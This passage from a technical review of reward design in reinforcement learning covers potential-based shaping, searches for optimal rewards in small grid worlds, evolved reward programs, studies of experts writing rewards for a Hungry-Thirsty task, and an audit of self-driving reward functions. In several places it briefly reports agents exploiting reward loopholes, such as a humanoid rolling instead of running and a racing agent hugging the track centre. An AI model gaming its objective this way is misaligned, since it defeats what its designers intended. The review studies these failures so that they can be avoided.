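The two expressions are equal. If both agents have the same experiences, their Q-value estimates change by the same amounts and always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action has the highest Q-value. The agents also behave identically under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, such as the common rule of usually taking the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.

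The potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state, which experience gradually corrects. If the agent stores its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends writing the guess directly into the table. A neural network has no such table, so adding the bonus to the reward remains useful. However, Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the exact equivalence holds for neural networks.

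### A safe bonus can still be a bad one

The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Every optimal action would then have a shaped value of zero and every other action a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need reinforcement learning, but Ng and colleagues suggest approximating them. In one grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time, they estimated the remaining steps by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8.

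Even the ideal potential can fail if the agent's initial estimates are wrong. Müller and Kudenko tested it with a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid. With initial Q-values of 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the far corner, and with 0.01 it learned even more steadily. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When the values start at 1, every action, including the best, turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try all of them, perhaps several times. When they start at −1, the first poor action the agent tries may turn out better than estimated, and the agent may then repeat it.

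Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones can correct the mismatch. In theory this doesn't change which behavior is best, but in a second grid experiment by Müller and Kudenko, with a reward only at the goal, only one of the constants tested worked within 250,000 steps for each initial value. In a neural-network experiment on Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, only two of the constants tested let agents solve the task reliably.

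Khabibullaev and Dandekar used 160 training runs, ten per condition, to study the choice of potential separately from the theorem's guarantee. They fixed their methods and statistical tests in advance. Their agent used PPO, saw only the squares near it, and had to cross a 9-by-9 grid. In the harder version, a line of lava with one gap blocked the way, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. A potential based on the shortest walkable path led to faster learning than the sparse reward did. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable improvement. None of the 20 agents trained with a bonus like the bicycle's, which rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, learned the task.

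The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training, because final states, including lava, must have a potential of 0. Potentials on this grid ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so halfway across, a step into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so they never make dying optimal. But an agent that has just started learning is guided only by the immediate bonus. A physical robot might be damaged before the guarantee becomes relevant.

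*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. No potential can correct the objective either. If a humanoid is rewarded for distance and covers the most ground by rolling, it will still do best to roll.

### A test on a running humanoid

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids or simple machines. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tried it on a simulated MIT Humanoid with fixed arms and ten leg joints controlled by the policy. The baseline reward encouraged following commanded speeds and turns, and penalized falling, high torques and jerky movement. They added three common shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. At every step, the agent received each term's score in the direct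 version and the change in that score in the potential-based version. They did ten training runs for each of the three conditions (baseline, direct and potential-based) and compared them all on the baseline reward alone.

All three conditions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, a difference that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. It was also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. The baseline policies tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. Direct shaping influenced the final behaviour more. Its policies ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based ones settled at 0.639.

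The difference was larger when the researchers varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance hardly changed with the potential-based terms. With large weights on the directly added terms, the policies ran less well to get a higher shaping score, especially when the term rewarded an upright torso, since a running body naturally sways and leans into turns.

Part of this robustness probably comes from a change that Jeon and colleagues made to the formula. They found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the bonus, so they set it to 1 there while still training with 0.99. This gives up exact invariance. The discounted sum of the bonuses over a long run becomes

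$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

Apart from the constant, this is the same total as direct shaping with about 1% of the weight. The tuned weight of the upright-torso term was 5 in the direct version and 1 in the potential-based version, so the potential-based term had roughly 1/500 as much influence on which policy was optimal. Even at ten times its tuned weight, the potential-based term had much less influence than the weakest direct term in the sweep. The benchmark therefore supports the advice to reward changes in a score, because a badly chosen weight does less damage. It does not test whether direct terms with very small weights would have been just as robust.

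### Learned potentials and wider guarantees

The theorem also holds when the potential changes during training, provided that each bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it reaches. Bahrpeyma traces this result to Devlin and Kudenko in 2012. Because of this result, a program can learn the potential while the agent trains.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision language model to learn the potential. The model receives a short description of the goal and pairs of images from the agent's experience, and chooses which image in each pair shows more progress. A second network learns a score from these choices, which serves as the potential. The choices were often poor. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% on seven robot-arm tasks, where always picking the image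 in the same position would score 49.5%. The method clearly improved on the sparse reward on five of the tasks, and helped slightly on the two where the choices were no better than chance. Adding a score learned from such choices directly to the task reward did about as well on two tasks, but interfered with learning on three others.

To test how much bad advice the agents could tolerate, the researchers replaced the model with a simulated judge of known accuracy on a door-opening task and ran each setting 20 times. Agents learned to open the door even when every choice the judge made was wrong. They started more slowly than agents with the sparse reward alone but later overtook them, possibly because the bad advice made them explore more widely. This is good evidence that errors in a potential delay learning but don't change the goal, at least on a task that the agent can sometimes solve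 by chance.

Other work extends the guarantee to bonuses that do not have the potential form, such as those for visiting unfamiliar states. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus at each step, so that the bonus does not make an action that is worse for the task look better overall. According to Bahrpeyma, this kept the benefit of an exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections had lost it. The guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy. Such proofs need checking, because a 2022 analysis found that a 2015 method for converting any reward into potential form can change the optimal policy.

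Most reward search has none of these guarantees. Changing the weight of an alive bonus or an energy penalty generally changes which policy is optimal, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that this is also true of the rewards its language model writes. Searching only over potentials would avoid that risk, because the outer loop could affect only how quickly and reliably the agent learns. But it would also rule out some useful rewards, since an agent with limited memory or foresight can do better on the task objective with a reward that changes the optimal policy.

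## Exhaustive and genetic search in small simulated worlds

Researchers wanted to find out whether an agent can do better with a reward that changes the optimal policy. They built worlds small enough that they could train an agent on thousands of rewards and compare the results.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues posed the problem in 2009 as part of their comparison between rewards and evolved drives. A longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), develops the formal statement. Let $A$ be a learning agent, including its algorithm and settings, $\mathcal{R}_A$ the set of rewards it could use, and $P$ a probability distribution over environments. The agent spends its lifetime in one environment $E$ drawn from $P$ and produces a history $h$, the record of everything it observed and did. The optimal reward is

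$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E\rangle}\,[G(h)]$$

where $\langle A(r), E\rangle$ stands for agent $A$ learning from reward $r$ in environment $E$, and $G$ is the task objective, or fitness. The history includes the agent's early mistakes, so a reward that speeds up learning scores better even if the final policy is the same. Averaging over environments favours rewards that are useful in all of them, and leaves the agent to learn the details of its own environment.

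One candidate is the fitness-based reward, whose total over a lifetime equals $G$. If $\mathcal{R}_A$ contains it, the optimal reward has at least as high an expected fitness. This guarantee needs almost no assumptions because it follows from the definition of a maximum, but it does not establish whether any other reward is better, or by how much. It also applies only to true expected fitness, not to the noisy estimates that a search compares.

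### Paying an agent to open boxes

The Boxes world is a 6×6 grid divided by walls into four 3×3 rooms, which are connected by gaps. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, which allows six layouts. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately after opening it. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step, after which it is hungry again.

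The agent used Q-learning with a table of values, a discount factor of 0.99 and occasional random actions. Its reward could depend on its hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on its location. Hunger and box states have seven combinations, and Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 ways of assigning them numbers between −1 and 1. This is a coarse search, since trying five values for each combination would take 78,125 rewards. They scored each reward with the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best out of several, so a reward was less likely to score poorly because of the agent's settings.

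They ran the search under two conditions. In the "constant" condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the "step" condition, it lived for 20,000 steps, but food appeared only in the second half. The table shows the winning rewards and the best fitness-based rewards, which can have only two values, one for having just eaten and one for everything else.

| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
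|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

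In both conditions, agents ate more meals over a lifetime with the winning reward than with the best fitness-based reward, averaged over 200 sampled environments. The reason is easiest to see in the step condition. During the first 10,000 steps, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to learn about boxes. The winning reward is −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening boxes reduces the penalty, so the agent learns where they are and how to open them. Once food appears, this agent eats at a nearly constant rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward still has to learn that opening a box leads to food.

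The winning reward also made the agent run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even longer but did not stop to eat. A bonus for opening boxes therefore helps only if it is small enough relative to the reward for eating.

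The small negative rewards in the fitness-based columns matter too. This agent's Q-values start close to zero, so a small penalty for every hungry step makes these initial values too high, which encourages the agent to try new actions. When Singh and colleagues fixed the reward for hungry steps at 0, the agent did much worse, presumably because it lost this incentive to explore.

### Hidden food and an agent with no memory

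In the second experiment, the agent looked for worms in a 3×3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. One worm lay at the end of a corridor, and the agent could not detect it from any other square. After the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. This agent built a model of its environment from experience and planned with it at every step. However, the model was built as if the current observation described the full state of the environment, so the agent ignored which corridors it had just checked.

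The reward had two weighted terms:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,[\text{satiated}] + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$. The second term is larger for actions the agent has not taken recently. With the fitness-based reward ($\beta_F = 1$, $\beta_c = 0$), the agent ate about 1.1 worms on average in 10,000 steps. An agent that acted at random ate 60.5. The best reward had weights of 0.147 and 0.989, and its agent ate 408.7.

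The agent with the fitness-based reward got stuck because its model predicted food in places where it had found food before. Rewarding neglected actions made the agent search the corridors systematically despite this false prediction. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed the problem, because the agent was already following the best policy according to its faulty model.

These experiments prove that a reward other than the objective can be better for some agents, and a researcher can see why by following the agent around the grid. But the researchers chose the probability of a box closing to make running between the boxes worthwhile, and they included the recency term because they expected exploration to help. The results therefore do not show how often such rewards exist in other tasks, or whether an engineer who did not know the answer would think to include the right terms.

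### When a limited agent needs a different reward

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by two of the researchers behind the Boxes experiment, explains these gains as compensation for an agent's limits. Let $R_O$ be the objective reward, which expresses the designer's goals directly, and $R^*$ the best reward for a particular limited agent. If $J$ is the expected score on the designer's objective, then

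$$J(\text{limited agent}, R_O) \;\leq\; J(\text{limited agent}, R^*) \;\leq\; J(\text{unlimited agent}, R_O)$$

The first inequality is the earlier guarantee. The second holds because an unlimited agent, which can use its whole history and any amount of computation, already gets the highest possible score when it maximises the objective. A designed reward can therefore make up some of the difference between a limited agent and an unlimited one, but it cannot improve the score when there is no difference.

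Sorg tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent looked for a worm in the same three corridors, but now it could see where the worm was. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to find a path to the worm. With a planning depth of eight or more, no reward could beat the objective reward. With a depth of zero, the agent acted at random under any reward. At the depths in between, a bonus for neglected actions helped, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

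Limited memory has a similar effect. In a longer version of the hidden-worm experiment, the best reward raised the average from almost zero to 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.1153 per step, so the better reward did not fully make up for the missing memory.

Another agent had an inaccurate model of its world. In the Dark Room environment, two adjacent squares looked identical to the agent, and with the objective reward it repeatedly entered and left the room on the same side. Sorg added a penalty for visiting places where the model's predictions had been poor, and a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions so that the agent would build a model. The agent learned to go around the room, and its average rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step. The best policy that avoids the room averages 0.0903.

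The same kind of reward helped in Windy World, where a fan pushed the agent back in a way its model could not represent. Sorg also swapped the rewards between the two worlds. In Windy World, the reward tuned for the Dark Room scored 0.0782, compared with 0.0806 for the reward tuned there and 0.0335 for the objective reward. The reward terms probably transferred well because they described the agent's errors rather than the layout of either world, although the two grids are similar, which makes this a weak test of transfer.

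When an agent's lifetime is short, the best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, eating a worm is worth 0.04 and eating a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. A Q-learning agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn this. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward heavily penalised eating fish, because the agent would not have had enough time to benefit from what it learned. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms. With the best version of the objective reward, fishing became worthwhile only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps.

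The lifetime at which the best reward switched to favoring fish also depended on how often the agent took random actions, since a random action could make it eat the worm on the way. So the best reward depends on the agent's settings and lifespan as well as on the task. A designer who used the best reward for a 20,000-step lifetime but trained the agent for 50,000 steps would get an agent that avoids fish.

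Given enough time in an unchanging environment, an agent might eventually learn the best policy from the objective reward alone. Even then, a different reward could increase the total objective reward it earns over its lifetime by helping it learn faster. This advantage disappears only if early performance does not count or the agent loses nothing while learning.

### Adjusting the reward during one lifetime

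Exhaustive search takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward must be tested over many complete lifetimes. Sorg's alternative, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), changes the reward gradually while a single agent is running. It estimates the gradient of the objective with respect to the reward's parameters $\beta$, which is the direction in which a small change to $\beta$ increases the objective fastest.

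The method applies to agents that plan. From its current observation $o$, the agent looks $H$ steps ahead using a model $T$ of how the world responds, and gives each action a score:

$$Q^H(o,a;\beta) = R(o,a;\beta) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_b Q^{H-1}(o',b;\beta)$$

It then chooses each action with a probability $\mu(a)$ proportional to $e^{\tau Q^H(o,a;\beta)}$, so higher-scoring actions are more likely, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the agent prefers them. Changing $\beta$ changes the scores, and therefore the policy. Since the derivatives of the scores follow almost the same recursion as the scores themselves, the agent can compute them while it plans. After each action $a_t$, it updates two quantities:

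$$z \leftarrow \xi z + \tau\Big[\nabla_\beta Q^H(a_t) - \sum_b \mu(b)\, \nabla_\beta Q^H(b)\Big]$$

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha\, r_O\, z$$

The vector $z$ records how each parameter affected the probability of the agent's recent actions, and $\xi \in [0, 1)$ makes older actions count for less. If the agent receives an objective reward $r_O$, the second update changes the parameters, scaled by the learning rate $\alpha$, to make those actions more likely. The full formula also has an optional term that keeps the parameters from growing without limit.

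Suppose the agent enters a corridor it has not visited for a while and finds a worm. If a higher weight on the recency term would have made that choice more likely, PGRD raises the weight. The agent plans with the new reward from the next step, so it can test the change without starting a new lifetime.

Sorg tried PGRD in the corridor world with a separate parameter for every combination of observation and action. There were 324 parameters, which would make exhaustive search impossible. PGRD improved agents that planned too few steps ahead but, as the theory predicts, did not help an agent that already planned far enough. When Sorg gave the agents a false model with no walls between the corridors, learning took more than ten times as long, but agents at every planning depth tested eventually reached the best possible performance. The agent that planned only one step ahead learned fastest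 here because it did not use the model.

For that last agent, reward design becomes ordinary policy learning. With one step of planning, an action's score is its reward, so a table of rewards is the same as a table of action preferences. Sorg proves that PGRD then reduces to an existing algorithm for learning policies directly. A reward with hundreds of free parameters may therefore just encode a good policy for one world, while a reward with a few general terms is more likely to be useful in other worlds.

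PGRD also needs to receive the objective as a signal during the agent's life, and its convergence proof assumes a fixed model. It usually ends at a local optimum, where no small change to the reward helps but a completely different reward might. Sorg assumes throughout that designers know what they want, but acknowledges that an autonomous car might drive on the hard shoulder because nobody thought to penalise that.

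### The Hungry-Thirsty world

The other experiment in the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues uses the same 6×6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat at the food square, but only when it is not thirsty. Drinking removes its thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% at each later step. Eating removes its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness, while drinking adds nothing. The locations of food and water vary between lifetimes, with 12 possible layouts, and each lifetime lasts 75,000 steps. Later studies of experts who write rewards by hand also use this world.

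The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such rewards, and the best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so most of its rewards come from the top row, where thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever has a return of −5, while one that could stay at the water and never become thirsty would have a return of −1. Learning to drink is therefore worthwhile even before the agent has found food. But a single meal earns at least 0.5, which gives the agent a good reason to leave the water.

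All the rewards that outperformed the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, with performance peaking at 0.04. This pattern is stronger evidence that penalizing thirst helps than the top score alone. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer than the best reward did, but their agents spent too little time eating.

*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) tested another gradient method in this world. The method runs a complete lifetime, works backwards through every learning update to calculate how the reward affected fitness, and then adjusts the reward for the next lifetime. When an agent had eaten nothing, there was no gradient to follow, so the program changed the reward semi-randomly. After more than 100 lifetimes, which took minutes rather than hours, it found a reward almost as good as the best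 one from the exhaustive search.

However, a very simple reward that ignores thirst, giving 1 for eating and −0.1 at every other step, also did slightly better than the one the gradient method found. Dabney and Barto used a different learning algorithm and a different rule for choosing actions from Singh and colleagues, which may explain why the thirst penalty mattered less. This result is a reason to require a search to beat a sensible hand-written reward as well as a naive one.

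Dabney and Barto also tried using the true value of each state and action directly as the reward in a simple navigation task. The agent did worse than it did with random negative rewards, apparently because it found a loop of states that gave more reward than reaching the goal. Using the same kind of information as a potential, together with the task reward, worked well.

### Evolving reward programs

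A table of four numbers is easy to search, but the table grows quickly as the reward depends on more variables. Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved small programs instead in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010). Each program takes variables such as hunger and thirst and outputs a number that the agent uses in its reward. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), a two-page companion paper, describes the main comparisons.

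The programs are written in Push, a language in which instructions place numbers on a stack and combine the ones at the top. As an illustration, suppose thirst is 1 when the agent is thirsty and 0 otherwise. The program

$$\text{thirst} \quad {-0.04} \quad \times \quad {-0.01} \quad +$$

multiplies thirst by −0.04 and then adds −0.01. It gives −0.05 for a thirsty agent and −0.01 for one that is not, the same as the top row of the table above. A mutation might change −0.04 to −0.03 or replace the multiplication with another operation. Genetic programming can also combine two programs by exchanging parts of them.

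The search starts from random programs and scores each one by how much Q-learning agents eat when they train on it in a sample of Hungry-Thirsty layouts. Selection depends only on this score, so a program with no obvious connection to food can survive if its agents eat a lot.

With hunger and thirst as its only inputs, the best evolved program outperformed the winner of the exhaustive search. As Niekum notes, the advantage came from not having to choose reward values from a coarse grid. The result does not show that programs are better than tables, because any program with two yes-or-no inputs can produce only four different rewards. When the programs could also use the agent's position, the search started more slowly but overtook the two-input version after about ten generations and ended with a slightly better reward.

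Niekum then added two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. Evolution slowed only a little, which suggests that the search could learn to ignore them. An exhaustive search would have had to test separate rewards for each value of these inputs. This is encouraging for larger problems, where designers may not know which variables matter, but four irrelevant inputs are few compared with the 348 numbers that describe the standard humanoid.

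According to a genetic programming bibliography's summary of the paper by Niekum and colleagues, evolved rewards gave small gains in the ordinary Hungry-Thirsty world and larger gains when the world changed during the agent's life or the agent had less time to learn. In these cases, the agent has less chance to correct a poor start through experience, so information built into the reward is more valuable.

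All these searches use a fitness score that the researchers wrote. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) instead simulates birth and death in a population of learning agents, so selection depends partly on survival and reproduction. An explicit score is more convenient for practical reward design because it lets an engineer specify the task. Faust and colleagues kept such a score when they applied evolutionary search to simulated robots, but they evolved the weights of terms that people had chosen rather than whole programs.

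## Studies of experts who design rewards by hand

A computer can test thousands of rewards in the Hungry-Thirsty world, but an engineer usually has time for only a few. Booth and colleagues studied how people choose rewards. They first surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, drawn from two US universities and the AI research divisions of two large companies. Half had most recently worked on a robotics task, and 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error.

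Most respondents judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else wrote. Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it. When learning stalled at poor performance, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings. Someone who changes both at once can't tell which one caused the problem.

### Thirty experts and one small grid

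Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for the Hungry-Thirsty world. The participants came from four US research universities: 17 doctoral students, five research master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. To count as an expert, a participant had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

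Each session lasted an hour. Participants chose the four numbers of the reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud as they worked. They tried to produce an agent that spent as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, and a graph showed this score during training. Participants received $40, plus $10 if the agent the researchers later trained from their submission was among the ten best. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 had a 4×4 grid.

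Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two tried just one. Each reward was a list of four numbers, one for each state of the agent: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The plain task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry. Any of the available algorithms could learn from this metric, but 97% of the participants shaped their reward anyway. Some gave reasons for each number, while one participant chose a number by saying "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

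To test whether a reward was valid, the researchers calculated its optimal policy with value iteration, which uses a complete description of the environment instead of experience, so the result doesn't depend on luck or training time. They counted the reward as valid if this policy scored as well on the task as the optimal policy for the plain metric. 83% of the submitted rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were when food and water were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants' rewards would fail in that layout even if the agent learned perfectly.

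### Why one expert's agent should drink for ever

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. The participant set the reward to 1.0 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone, and −1.0 for both. These values match the participant's ranking, but the optimal policy under them is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

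A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the 4×4 grid, and an agent that drinks at every step never becomes thirsty. That agent earns 0.3 per step. If it instead walks to the food and is lucky enough to arrive before thirst returns, it still has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it eats ten times on average and is thirsty after the last meal.

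| Stage of the trip | Steps | Reward | Reward for drinking instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 | 8.65 | 3.00 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.00 | 2.70 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 | 8.70 |

Drinking earns more than three times as much, and most trips would go worse than this one, since the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food. If the food is only three steps away, repeated trips average about 0.32 per step under the same assumptions, which is very close to what drinking earns.

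The participant had judged how good it is to be in each state for a moment. A reinforcement-learning agent instead maximises accumulated reward, so it also matters how long the agent can stay in a state and what it must go through to reach a better one. Every episode has the same length, so subtracting 0.3 from all four numbers gives [−1.3, 0, −0.65, 0.7] and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The positive sign of the 0.3 is therefore not the problem in itself. After the subtraction, a hungry agent loses 1.3 per step by being thirsty and gains only 0.7 by eating. In the best reward from the exhaustive search by Singh and colleagues, the loss is 0.04 and the gain is 0.51.

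Most participants (83%) judged states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. But even participants who were aware of accumulation could write an invalid reward. One warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which is invalid when food and water are in opposite corners. Under this reward, the agent earns 0.45 more on average from a meal than from a drink, but eating carries a 10% risk of a nine-step walk back. Each step of that walk earns 0.55 less than drinking, so the expected loss is 0.495, which is more than the gain. With a three-step walk, the expected loss falls to 0.165 and eating is worthwhile.

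### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

A valid reward can still be a poor choice for a particular algorithm. Let $J(r, D)$ be the expected task score of a policy trained with reward $r$, averaged over a set $D$ of learning contexts. Booth and colleagues call a reward $r_1$ overfitted to a smaller set $D_1$ if there is an alternative $r_2$ such that

$$J(r_1, D_1) > J(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad J(r_1, D) < J(r_2, D)$$

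To look for overfitting in the experts' work, the researchers trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three algorithms at standard settings: PPO, DDQN (a refinement of DQN) and A2C, which learns a policy together with estimates of state values. The score was the total number of steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if another reward tried by the same participant beat it by at least 20,000, or four steps per episode, with any one of the algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure. One participant submitted a reward that scored 1,031 with DDQN and had abandoned one that scored 138,092.

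This measure is looser than the formal definition. A reward that was the best choice for PPO and A2C would still count as overfitted if it lost to an alternative with DDQN. Booth and colleagues also did not check whether the final reward was better with the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen, so some participants may just have picked a worse reward. When the researchers instead compared averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. The bonus depended only on how well the reward worked with the submitted algorithm, so participants had no reason to care about the others.

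The computational experiments control the context much better. Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values, discarded some rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, and kept 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward, then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. They compared the rankings of rewards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.07 means that only 53.5% of pairs of rewards are in the same order under both discount factors.

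These figures probably overstate how much a sensible designer has to worry. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so a reward may be valid at 0.99 and invalid at 0.8. Random variation between runs also changes the order of rewards that are about equally good. But the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, and tau was still only 0.11 when it varied.

The researchers then retested the top rewards with 1,000 new runs each. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the winner in one context beat a leading reward from another context, as overfitting would predict. Both exceptions involved [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at a discount factor of 0.99. This reward did about as well as the original winner at a discount factor of 0.5 and better than the original winner at 0.8. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, with no term for thirst. It was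 less robust to a change in the learning rate, and clearly lost to the winner at the higher rate.

For the neural-network algorithms, Booth and colleagues used 107 rewards that the participants had tried and that were valid in the easy layouts. The rankings of these rewards were somewhat similar under PPO and A2C (tau = 0.25), but tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for every other pair of algorithms. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, whose agents hardly ever ate. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large but smaller than before, as expected when the most extreme case is picked from many.

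The plain task metric was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C, so none of the experts' shaping helped these two algorithms. This result does not carry over to tasks like turning an object with a robot hand, where agents with a sparse reward learned almost nothing. But it suggests trying the plain metric first and shaping only if learning fails.

### Searching for the reward and the settings together

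Automated methods usually find a good reward first, then keep it fixed while they tune other design choices, such as the structure of the neural network. Booth and colleagues suggest that this may work less well than searching for the reward and the other choices together. Suppose reward A scores 60 with the current network and 65 with a larger one, while reward B scores 50 with the current network and 90 with the larger one. A search that fixes the reward first will choose A and end with 65, but a joint search can find the combination that scores 90.

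However, joint search needs more training runs. With 100 rewards and ten networks, testing every combination takes 1,000 runs, compared with about 110 for the two-stage method. Booth and colleagues inferred the advantage of joint search from their rankings and did not compare the two methods directly, so it is unclear how often the extra runs would be worthwhile.

They also recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers who compare two algorithms could then tune a training reward for each and score both on the same task objective. If they use a single reward tuned for one of the algorithms, the comparison favours that algorithm.

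### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers who publish a reward do not have the one-hour limit that participants in the grid study had. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details. They developed eight checks, of which the first five identify faults and the last three give warnings.

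| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 papers rewarded a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane |
| Order of preference | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | The other 2 accepted far more crashes than society does |
| Loopholes that agents learn | No catastrophic cases, but one racing agent kept to the centre of the track at the expense of its racing line |
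| Missing outcomes | All 10 rewards lacked at least one, such as passenger comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | An invented example only |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers left out part of the problem, such as the discount factor |

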